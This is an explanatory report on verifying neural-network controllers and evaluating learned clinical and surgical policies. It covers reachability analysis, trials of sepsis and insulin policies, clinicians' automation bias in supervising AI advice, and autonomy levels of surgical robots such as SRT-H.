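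An engineer wants to prove that the speed v stays below 0.65 metres per second whenever the distance is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. The first term lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0 and 0.1, so their difference, v, must lie between 0.4 and 0.7. This range includes speeds above 0.65, so it does not prove the property. The property may still be true, because the upper bound combines the highest value of the first term with the lowest value of the second, and these occur at different distances.

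Splitting the range at 1.0 metre solves the problem. Below 1.0, the second term is zero and v is d − 0.4, which is at most 0.6. Above 1.0, the two terms combine to exactly 0.6. The speed never exceeds 0.6, so the property holds. Leading verification programs use a similar method called branch and bound. They calculate limits as formulas in the inputs, split any undecided case, and continue until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

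*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists test problems with networks of up to 138 million parameters, the largest being an image classifier. The properties to be verified for vision networks tend to be narrow. One set of problems, intended for indoor robots, checks whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Two sets of control problems cover properties more directly relevant to safety or stability, but their networks have only 275 to about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

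Verification programs can also contain bugs. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the running software, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Rounding matters most when a policy only just meets a limit.

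### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates where a robot could end up after many decisions, which limits on a single output do not show. It begins with a set of possible starting states and calculates a region that contains every state the robot could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these regions overlaps the unsafe states, the robot is safe for that period, according to the model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also describes the reverse calculation, which starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that could lead to them.

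The calculated regions are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each step. An overlap with the unsafe states may therefore be a false alarm. Tighter regions take longer to calculate.

In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett presented CLIPPER, which applies branch and bound jointly to a neural network and the machine it controls. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. The controllers are small, some with only 20 to 100 units per layer. CLIPPER handled ten of the problems, more than any other tool in the comparison. It proved the required property in six. In the other four, sampled runs indicated that the property was false, so CLIPPER only calculated the reachable regions.

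CLIPPER took half a second to prove a property of a cruise control system with six variables, compared with 10 to 111 seconds for the other tools that succeeded, but it proved nothing about any larger system. No tool solved the 12-variable drone problem or the docking spacecraft problem, which has only four variables. A model of a six-jointed robot arm needs 12 variables just for the position and speed of each joint, and more if it includes a person. The proofs also cover a version of each system that moves in separate time steps, which only approximates continuous movement.

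Engineers can calculate reachable regions for larger systems if they need to prove less. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) does this for six linked drones, a system with 72 variables, and takes about 0.2 seconds to calculate the regions for two seconds of flight. For a simulated ten-jointed arm, the calculated range of hand positions was 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the range in 100,000 sampled runs. Splitting the problem into 512 parts reduced this to about 1.5 times. A robot that relied on such a region would keep further from people than necessary.

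Longer predictions are harder. When Shen and Chou extended the prediction period for a single drone with a neural controller, 42% of the calculations produced infinitely large regions without splitting, and 24% did with it. They also say that contact between objects remains difficult, and contact is central to most work with a robot arm. Vision-language-action models are also far larger than the controllers in CLIPPER's tests.

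### From the model to the world

Engineers might prove that a robot arm is safe by assuming that a person walks at no more than 1.6 metres per second and that the distance sensor is accurate to within 5 centimetres. If someone stumbles towards the arm at 2.5 metres per second, the proof no longer applies. Engineers can measure many such quantities and allow for larger errors, but larger allowances enlarge the reachable regions and can make a proof impossible. They can also design the system to monitor the assumptions during use and switch to a fallback controller when any of them fails.

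The assumptions behind a sepsis proof are harder to check, because confounding in the records biases the transition probabilities. In the earlier example, doctors withheld fluid from patients who looked overloaded. A model checker using those records would calculate a survival probability of 0.95 for a policy that gives everyone fluid. The arithmetic would be correct, but the policy would endanger the patients who looked overloaded. Finding the mistake requires information from outside the records, such as a clinician's examination or trial outcomes.

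## Trials of learned treatment policies with patients

Trials can show what happens to patients when staff use a learned policy, something researchers can only estimate from records and models. Researchers usually prepare for trials in steps, starting with tests in which the policy cannot affect anyone's care. Few learned treatment policies have advanced beyond analysis of past records.

### The evidence ladder

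Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy in six steps, called an evidence ladder.

| Step | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the model describe the clinical decision faithfully? | Review of the states, actions and rewards by the people affected |
| 2. Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Checks for coverage, confounding, missing data and timing |
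| 3. Estimation | Would the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with simple comparisons |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, altered assumptions and worst cases |
| 5. Prospective study | Does the policy help in everyday care? | Silent mode, micro-randomised trials, controlled introduction |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after release? | Monitoring, repeated audits and governance |

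Later steps depend on earlier ones but do not replace them. For example, a trial might find that a policy helps patients on average but include too few people with heart failure to show that the policy harms them.

Zhao proposed the ladder based on a selective review of the literature, and it is not an established rule. It sets no thresholds for moving to the next step, such as a minimum effective sample size or a minimum period of running silently. Zhao also expects the route to vary with risk. A phone message that costs little and does no lasting harm can be tested on people much sooner than a drug dose.

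### Silent mode

In silent mode, the system runs on live cases, but staff cannot see its output. This tests whether laboratory results reach the software in time, whether it handles missing values, and whether current patients resemble those in the training data. Researchers can also count hazardous recommendations before any patient is exposed to them. Jia and colleagues' retrained sepsis policy recommended a sudden dose change for 8% of test patients. At that rate, a silent run on 200 patients would show about 16 such cases.

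Silent mode cannot show whether patients would do better under the policy, because nobody follows its recommendations. It also tests the policy only on patients whose treatment doctors have chosen. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor at noon and the doctor gives fluid instead. The policy's recommendation at four o'clock is then for a patient who has had the fluid, so it does not show what the policy would have recommended after the vasopressor.

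The developers of the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis policy, chose this approach. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary of a study that received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, describes a plan to run the system in two NHS trusts without showing its output to the clinicians on duty. The study had an estimated 15 participants, according to FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*. According to the registration of the follow-up study, the team showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. This is a useful check of the recommendations, but a weaker test of the live system than running it continuously on a ward.

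### Limited decision support

The next step is to show clinicians the advice and let them decide whether to follow it. Researchers can then check whether it arrives in time to be useful, whether staff understand it and how often they override it. Zhao wants studies to state when clinicians may override the system and how the analysis treats overrides.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the follow-up study's registration, describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. The study aimed to test feasibility before a large randomised trial, and Imperial College London planned to finish it in June 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry retrieved in June 2026, lists the status as unknown and the last update as February 2023, so the registry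 does not show whether the study enrolled anyone.

Researchers may need some sign of benefit to justify showing advice to clinicians, but early research seldom provides it. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a study protocol, proposes a "Clinician Turing Test" to address this problem. Clinicians would try to distinguish a ventilator assistant's treatment recommendations from those of real clinicians. The test could expose bizarre advice, but it would measure resemblance to ordinary practice rather than improvement in outcomes.

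### Micro-randomised trials

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person's treatment many times. For example, a phone app might have five moments a day, for six weeks, when it can suggest a walk. At each moment, the app randomly either sends the suggestion or does not, and the phone counts the person's steps over the next half hour. Each person is randomised 210 times, so a trial with 40 people has 8,400 randomisations. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, the trial can show whether a suggestion works, when it works and whether people start to ignore it.

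The probability of sending a suggestion can vary, as long as the researchers record it. Suppose the app sends one with probability 0.8 in dry weather and 0.2 in rain, and half of the moments are dry.

| Weather | Average steps after a suggestion | Average steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 300 | 260 |
| Rain | 140 | 100 |

The suggestion adds 40 steps in either weather. But 80% of suggestions go out in dry weather, so the plain average after a suggestion is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 140, or 268 steps. The average without one is 132, which makes the effect look like 136 steps. Dividing each observation by the probability of the choice the app made gives the correct effect of 40 steps. This is importance sampling again, but here the researchers set the probabilities themselves, so they do not have to guess how a doctor decided.

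Zhao credits HeartSteps, a line of research on encouraging physical activity through mobile devices, with helping to establish micro-randomised trials. Mobile-health studies randomise more often than studies of hospital treatment, but they usually measure an immediate response, such as steps, rather than lasting health. People may also tire of the messages, and a missing response may mean someone has stopped using the app.

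The design suits low-risk actions with quick effects. It would work poorly for sepsis dosing, even if randomizing doses were ethical, because a patient who dies after 18 dosing decisions has only one outcome, and researchers could not easily determine which decision contributed to it.

### Randomised controlled trials

A randomised controlled trial assigns each patient by chance to the learned policy or to usual care. This tends to balance the two groups, even on characteristics nobody recorded, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment no longer bias the comparison. The trial can also measure the effect of a whole course of treatment on outcomes such as survival.

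Survival trials need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from p₁ to p₂ with the usual 5% test, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 1,800 patients in total, while detecting a fall from 20% to 18% takes about 12,000. Sepsis trials of the smaller size are possible. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precision resuscitation with crystalloids in sepsis* lists a trial with 2,012 participants. An algorithm identifies one group of patients, and the electronic record system randomly assigns them to usual care or to an alert about which fluid to give. The registration does not describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning, but a learned dosing policy could be tested with the same design.

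For vasopressors, much of the evidence is still retrospective. One team used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings. It quotes the senior author, Romain Pirracchio, as saying the results show that such a rule "can improve the outcome of patients with septic shock". The results are estimates from past records, and Zhao warns against presenting such estimates as clinical improvement.

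The randomised REINFORCE trial used reinforcement learning to choose text messages that encourage people with diabetes to take their medicine. Any benefit could come partly from being reminded at all, so the trial report, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, suggests that future trials should separate the effect of the learning from that of ordinary, non-personalised messages. Adherence also varied more between patients than the researchers had expected, which made the estimate less precise than planned.

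### Three human trials in 50 studies

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied only on past records, two used a simulator, and three included a prospective trial with people. Those three trials treated 36 people in total, and none randomly assigned patients to the policy or usual care.

| | Insulin dosing | Brain stimulation | Incontinence training |
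|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 in hospital with type 2 diabetes | 4 with Parkinson's disease | 16 men after prostate surgery |
| Length | 5 days | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes at monthly visits | 3 months |
| Comparison | Before and after | Standard stimulation in the same patients | Before and after |
| Main result | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | 20–55% less energy, mostly similar symptoms | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

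**Insulin.** Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe the most gradual lead-up to a trial. They trained their policy on the records of 12,981 patients and first compared its doses with those of 15 doctors on 40 past cases. The policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In a separate review, a panel assessed the policy's advice for patients from another hospital, and endocrinologists then judged its advice at the bedside of 20 current patients.

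In the trial, doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while time at low glucose levels stayed at just over 1%. No patient had a severe episode of low glucose. Doctors used the system on a ward for five days without obvious harm, but 16 patients are too few to rule out uncommon harms. The trial also cannot show that the policy caused the improvement, because many of these patients would probably have improved anyway. They were in hospital to get their glucose under control, with standard meals and daily attention from specialists.

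*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy that controlled an implanted device, which sends electrical pulses into the brain to reduce tremor and slowness of movement. Every two seconds, the policy read a brain signal linked to Parkinson's disease and set the strength of the pulses between zero and the level the patient's clinicians had chosen. The policy acted without a doctor approving each step, though clinical experts supervised every session.

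The researchers collected some of the first training data by trying random pulse strengths on the patients, keeping the strengths above a lower limit for safety and comfort. They then retrained the policies between visits and tested the new versions. Levine and colleagues consider using a partly trained policy on patients out of the question, but this trial suggests an exception when the action has firm limits, its effects appear quickly and experts are present to stop it.

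The energy saving was statistically significant in all four patients. The researchers found no significant difference from standard stimulation on most symptom measures, but this is too weak to support their conclusion that the policy worked equally well. Each version of the controller ran for only 80 to 182 minutes per patient, so the tests could have missed a real loss of symptom control. Short supervised sessions also provide little evidence about months of use at home.

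**Incontinence.** Fan, Huang and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, 2026) tested an app that adjusts pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet timing. It might add 15 minutes of exercise for a man who is following the programme but still leaking, and it refers uncertain recommendations to a clinician. The men used it about five times a day, and their median leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 grams to 3.5. But incontinence after this operation typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so some of the men would have improved over three months without the app. Fan and colleagues therefore call their findings exploratory.

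The review covers only policies trained offline on health records, so it leaves out systems such as REINFORCE that learn while patients use them.

### A randomised trial of insulin advice

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a different system that included the comparison missing from Wang and colleagues' trial. The trial randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by software or chosen by senior specialists. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the software and 73.6% with the specialists.

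The trial tested whether the software was at least nearly as good as the specialists. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept a loss of up to 6 percentage points of time in range, about 86 minutes a day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the software's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end is above −6, so the software met this standard, but the interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that the software was better. This is much stronger evidence of similar performance than merely finding no significant difference, as the brain stimulation trial did.

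The specialists each had more than ten years of experience, which makes the result more impressive. Doctors reviewed every recommendation, so the trial does not show that the software could work alone. They adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, and the trial cannot show whether rejecting the other eight prevented any harm. All the patients were on specialist diabetes wards, and the trial excluded people who needed surgery or had severe infections.

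Ying and colleagues do not describe their software as reinforcement learning. Several of them also worked on Wang and colleagues' trial, but they cite a different study as the source of their algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers many kinds of computation. Ying and colleagues' trial therefore shows that hospitals can run a fair test of AI dosing advice, but it provides little evidence about whether policies trained by reinforcement learning would pass such a test.

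### Reporting guidelines

Two guidelines set out what researchers should report about trials of AI in medicine. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. Its items include who the users were, how they were trained, how often they followed the system's advice, what errors occurred and whether the developers changed the system during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general guideline for randomised trials, including the version of the algorithm, how poor-quality input data were handled, how the algorithm's output affected decisions, and an analysis of its errors.

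Both are reporting checklists that help readers judge what a trial tested. A study can satisfy every item and still find that a system is useless or dangerous. Wang and colleagues used the CONSORT-AI checklist and named version 1.0 of their system, although DECIDE-AI would have suited their study better because it had 16 patients and no control group. Ying and colleagues followed the general CONSORT guideline. They did not report a version number or whether the software changed during the 11 months in which they screened patients.

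### Can trials keep up with changing software?

Some developers object that randomised trials are too slow for software. Ying and colleagues finished screening patients in September 2022 and published their results 32 months later, in May 2025. In that time, a company could retrain its system several times, and doctors reading the article might be using a version that no trial had tested. Gao and colleagues updated their policies between monthly visits, so a conventional trial of any one version would have been out of date before it ended.

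Investigators can keep the policy's version fixed during the trial and examine later updates separately. The trial remains relevant after a small update, but an update large enough to make it inapplicable is also large enough to introduce new harms, which is a reason for more testing. These cases are hard to tell apart because retraining can have unintended effects.

Another approach is to test the learning procedure instead of a single version of the policy. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* is the protocol of a randomised trial for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In the trial, software recommends the form and intensity of each patient's talking therapy every week and adapts as results come in. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* also evaluated a system that kept learning.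 Such a trial's results apply to the whole procedure, including its early mistakes, but no longer apply if the developers change the reward, the available actions or the learning method.

Trials can also be faster. Ying and colleagues needed each patient for only five days, and they calculated that 142 participants would be enough because glucose sensors provide detailed measurements for each one. Assigning patients through the electronic record, as in the crystalloid trial, can reduce the work of running a large study. However, faster trials often measure less important outcomes. Five days of better glucose readings do not establish that patients will have fewer complications years later.

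The objection is strongest for messaging apps, which change often, carry little risk and can randomise continuously, and much weaker for sepsis dosing, where a wrong dose can kill. The AI Clinician's published plans were still at the feasibility stage more than four years after its first results. Even a slow trial of a fixed version would greatly improve on the current evidence.

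## Human supervision of clinical advice and surgical robots

Doctors in the insulin trials could reject any dose the software recommended. Developers often rely on this kind of override to keep a learned system safe, and some laws require it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The paper also warns that human oversight fails easily and that supervisors can introduce errors themselves.

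### When an override makes a system safer

To prevent harm, a supervisor must notice the error, have time to respond, know a better action and be free to take it. If each condition held independently in 90% of dangerous cases, all four would hold in about 66%.

A tired doctor may not notice a wrong dose that looks plausible. A surgeon who needs one second to react cannot stop an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second before it has travelled a centimetre, which is more than the width of some of the ducts that surgeons cut. A doctor who suspects that a sepsis dose is wrong may not know the right one, since experts still disagree about it. A junior doctor may also see the problem and hesitate to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. (Who is legally liable when the supervisor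 fails is a separate question.)

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In the first, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In the second, the person also detects errors in the system's output. In the third, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so the supervisor has to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice. An experiment that measures only how often people catch errors therefore leaves out a useful part of supervision, accepting good advice.

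### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They worked in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw an AI recommendation and could change the prescription. The research team included Komorowski, who led the work on the AI Clinician.

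The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as the output of an AI system that had done well on past records but had not been tested in a prospective trial. Two of the six recommendations were deliberately unsafe. One was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with raised blood pressure and leaky heart valves. Doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

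| | After safe advice (152 cases) | After unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the recommended doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |

The study's summary says that a higher share of doctors, 92%, rejected unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion and would not have stopped the doses themselves. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice, but might arrive too late on a real night shift. Doctors acting alone let through about one in six unsafe recommendations.

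Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice. This suggests that a hospital should let juniors use such a system only when a senior doctor is available. The researcher playing the nurse tried to persuade each doctor to accept one of the unsafe recommendations. Two doctors, both junior, accepted advice that they had been ready to stop.

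A doctor can reject an extreme dose and still move part of the way towards it, so whether a doctor would stop a dose does not fully measure its influence. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their own vasopressor prescription by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help.

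Unsafe advice was probably easier to catch in the experiment than it would be on a ward, because the doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and a third of all recommendations were unsafe, which gave doctors reason to stay alert. But a doctor on a ward can watch how a patient responds and correct a dose an hour later, whereas the experiment allowed only one decision per patient.

### The cost of stopping good advice

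The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. This matters more as the system improves, because safe recommendations then greatly outnumber unsafe ones. Let u be the share of recommendations that are unsafe, d the share of those that doctors stop, f the share of safe recommendations that doctors stop, and h the chance that the doctor's own dose is unsafe. An override reduces the number of unsafe treatments if:

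u × d × (1 − h) > (1 − u) × f × h

The left side counts unsafe recommendations that the doctor replaces with a safe dose, and the right side counts safe recommendations that the doctor replaces with an unsafe dose.

If 1% of recommendations are unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Overriding causes more unsafe treatments than it prevents if more than 2.8% of the doses doctors choose instead are unsafe. That threshold rises to 24% if 10% of recommendations are unsafe.

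Festor and colleagues applied a set of rules to hospital records in 2022 that classed about 2.2% of doctors' decisions as unsafe. With h at 2.2% and u at 1%, the override would prevent about 8 unsafe treatments per 1,000 recommendations and cause about 6. These numbers are only an illustration, because the two studies define "unsafe" differently and doctors would probably stop less advice from a system they had come to trust. Still, they show why a doctor's ability to reject advice is a weak safety argument without evidence of how often doctors reject it and what they do instead.

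### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

An explanation might expose a bad recommendation by revealing a bad reason for it. In the simulation, the screen showed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation:

- how much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on short-term mortality
- the five measurements that most influenced the recommendation
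- the three past patients who had influenced it most

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have judged the dose mainly against what they already knew.

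An earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), had a larger sample but a less realistic setting. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe on a computer for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation explained by a list of the most influential measurements. The AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour without an explanation and 85 mL an hour with one. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same in both cases.

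Evaluations should measure whether explanations help doctors rather than rely on doctors' opinions, because doctors' ratings of the explanations did not match their behaviour in either experiment. The doctors in the simulation rated explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated a type of explanation highly did not look at it more. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, which observed 24 intensive care clinicians using recommendations from the real AI Clinician, similarly found that explanations raised their confidence but did not seem to affect how often they agreed with the advice.

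Showing users how uncertain a system is can also lead to errors. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial, pharmacists checked whether bottles contained the right medicine. They could rely too much on an AI system that gave only a verdict. But when the system also showed its uncertainty, they more often rejected correctly filled medicines that it had advised them to accept.

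*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also found that some clinicians ignored treatment advice throughout, some relied on part of it in every decision, and others negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another. For instance, a doctor might give the recommended vasopressor but hold back the fluid until the next blood test. The patient then receives a combination that neither the policy nor the doctor would have chosen alone. Off-policy evaluation does not predict the result because it assumes that staff follow the whole recommendation.

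### Automation bias when errors are less obvious

Automation bias is much stronger in some other experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

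| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, while the intensive care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses. Two differences between the tasks could explain much of this gap. A mammogram rating that is one category too high is much harder to notice than an extreme drug dose, and the intensive care doctors had already prescribed their own doses before seeing the advice. Doctors might therefore miss moderate errors in a sepsis policy's advice much more often than they missed unsafe doses in the simulation.

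Mistrust does not reliably stop clinicians from accepting incorrect advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

Experience with a faulty system may not correct the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Their own decisions had produced evidence that seemed to confirm the system's mistake. Physicians who thought AI unreliable were affected just as much.

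Supervisors may also lose skill if software makes most decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found this concern in only a few studies, and none had tracked clinicians prospectively to measure the loss.

### Committing to a dose first

One way to reduce automation bias is to have the doctor decide before the machine's answer can influence the decision. Jia and colleagues designed their sepsis workflow this way, and the doctors in the simulation worked in the same order. If the system records both the first dose and the final one, the hospital can measure how much the advice influenced each decision:

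influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.20, the influence is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. The influence is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. The hospital could also require a second opinion whenever the first dose and the recommendation differ by more than a set amount, so that the doctor gets help without having to ask.

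The software should not receive the doctor's proposed dose before it makes a recommendation, because its opinion would no longer be independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett et al., 2026) reports that what clinicians tell an AI system can steer it toward either accurate or harmful advice.

The best direct evidence for judging first comes from outside medicine. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, researchers randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without any. Those who judged first were less likely to follow misleading advice. That group also had a separate review stage, so the order may not explain the whole effect.

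Committing to a judgment before seeing an AI system's output can reduce accuracy when the system is better than the person. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared people who saw the AI output from the start with people who saw it only after committing to their own reading of a medical image. Those who saw it from the start followed it more closely, whether it was right or wrong, and performed slightly better overall because the system was more accurate than they were. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial on diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they consulted an AI system first, 82% when they consulted it second and 75% without it. The system alone scored 87%. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but clinicians who consulted the system first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, which was significant.

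These results suggest that whether doctors decide before or after seeing the system's advice should depend on what trials have shown about the system. Nobody has shown that a learned sepsis policy doses better than doctors, so making the doctor decide first carries little risk. If a randomised trial did show a large benefit, the same design could lead to avoidable deaths by making doctors stick to their first choice. Deciding first also takes time that doctors may not have in an emergency.

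*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists other ways to make people think before they rely on AI. The software can show its recommendation only on request, impose a 30-second wait, or give an explanation with no recommendation. In a related proposal, evaluative AI, the software presents evidence for and against the option the person is considering. For sepsis, most of that evidence would come from the same hospital records as the policy and would have the same confounding.

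### Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

A surgeon supervising a robot has less time to catch a mistake than a doctor checking a dose, and some surgical mistakes are permanent. The amount of supervision a robot needs depends on what it does by itself. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed a widely used six-level scale of autonomy for medical robots.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
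| 0. No autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement | Remote-controlled arms for keyhole surgery |
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon moves the tool, and the robot guides or limits it | An arm that keeps a bone saw inside a planned boundary |
| 2. Task autonomy | The robot carries out a task that the surgeon has defined and started | A robot that mills bone to the surgeon's plan |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans, and the surgeon selects or approves one | STAR, an experimental robot that stitches bowel |
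| 4. High autonomy | The robot makes decisions during surgery while a surgeon supervises | Experimental only |
| 5. Full autonomy | The robot operates without a surgeon | None |

Most robots in operating theatres are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems* (Alexander, 2025) reports that the FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus for a market that Intuitive Surgical dominates. In all three companies' soft-tissue systems, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console.

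A 2024 review by Lee, Baker and colleagues classified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. It put 86% of them at level 1 and 6% at level 3. The review's version of the scale starts at level 1, so that level includes remote-controlled arms. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning. The long record of robotic surgery therefore mostly covers surgeons working through a machine, and it provides little evidence about surgeons supervising a learned policy.

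### SRT-H

In July 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University published results from SRT-H, a robot that learned one stage of gallbladder removal by imitation. In this stage, the surgeon closes and cuts the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. The team divided the stage into 17 tasks, including placing six clips and making two cuts.

SRT-H has two learned policies. The high-level policy uses camera images to produce a short instruction in plain language, such as to place the next clip. The low-level policy turns the images and that instruction into robot arm movements. If an arm drifts off target or misses its grip, the high-level policy can issue a correction, such as to move the arm slightly to the left, before the robot tries again. These corrections address a weakness of imitation learning, which is that one error leads to a situation the demonstrations never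 covered.

The team tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which it had seen in training. It completed the whole stage every time without human intervention, though more slowly than a surgeon. It made mistakes along the way but corrected them itself, so the 100% success rate measures only whether it completed the stage.

Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Unlike tissue in a patient, the tissue also did not bleed or move with breathing. Self-correction is most useful for errors that the robot can undo, such as a missed grip. If the robot cuts the wrong duct, no later instruction can reverse the cut.

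SRT-H is hard to place on the scale. It chose its own corrections without approval, as a level 4 robot would, but only within a single stage that people had selected and prepared. Its written instructions could make supervision easier because a surgeon could read what the robot is about to attempt, but the low-level policy might still carry them out incorrectly. A cautious design might let the robot place clips under observation and require a surgeon's approval before each of the two cuts, giving the surgeon time to check the anatomy.

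Robots have operated on living animals with considerable independence, but by a different method. In 2022, another Johns Hopkins team reported that the STAR robot had joined sections of bowel in living pigs. STAR generated plans for the stitches, and a person selected one for it to carry out. Its success is better evidence for planned stitching under supervision than for a policy that imitates surgeons and decides its next step as it goes.

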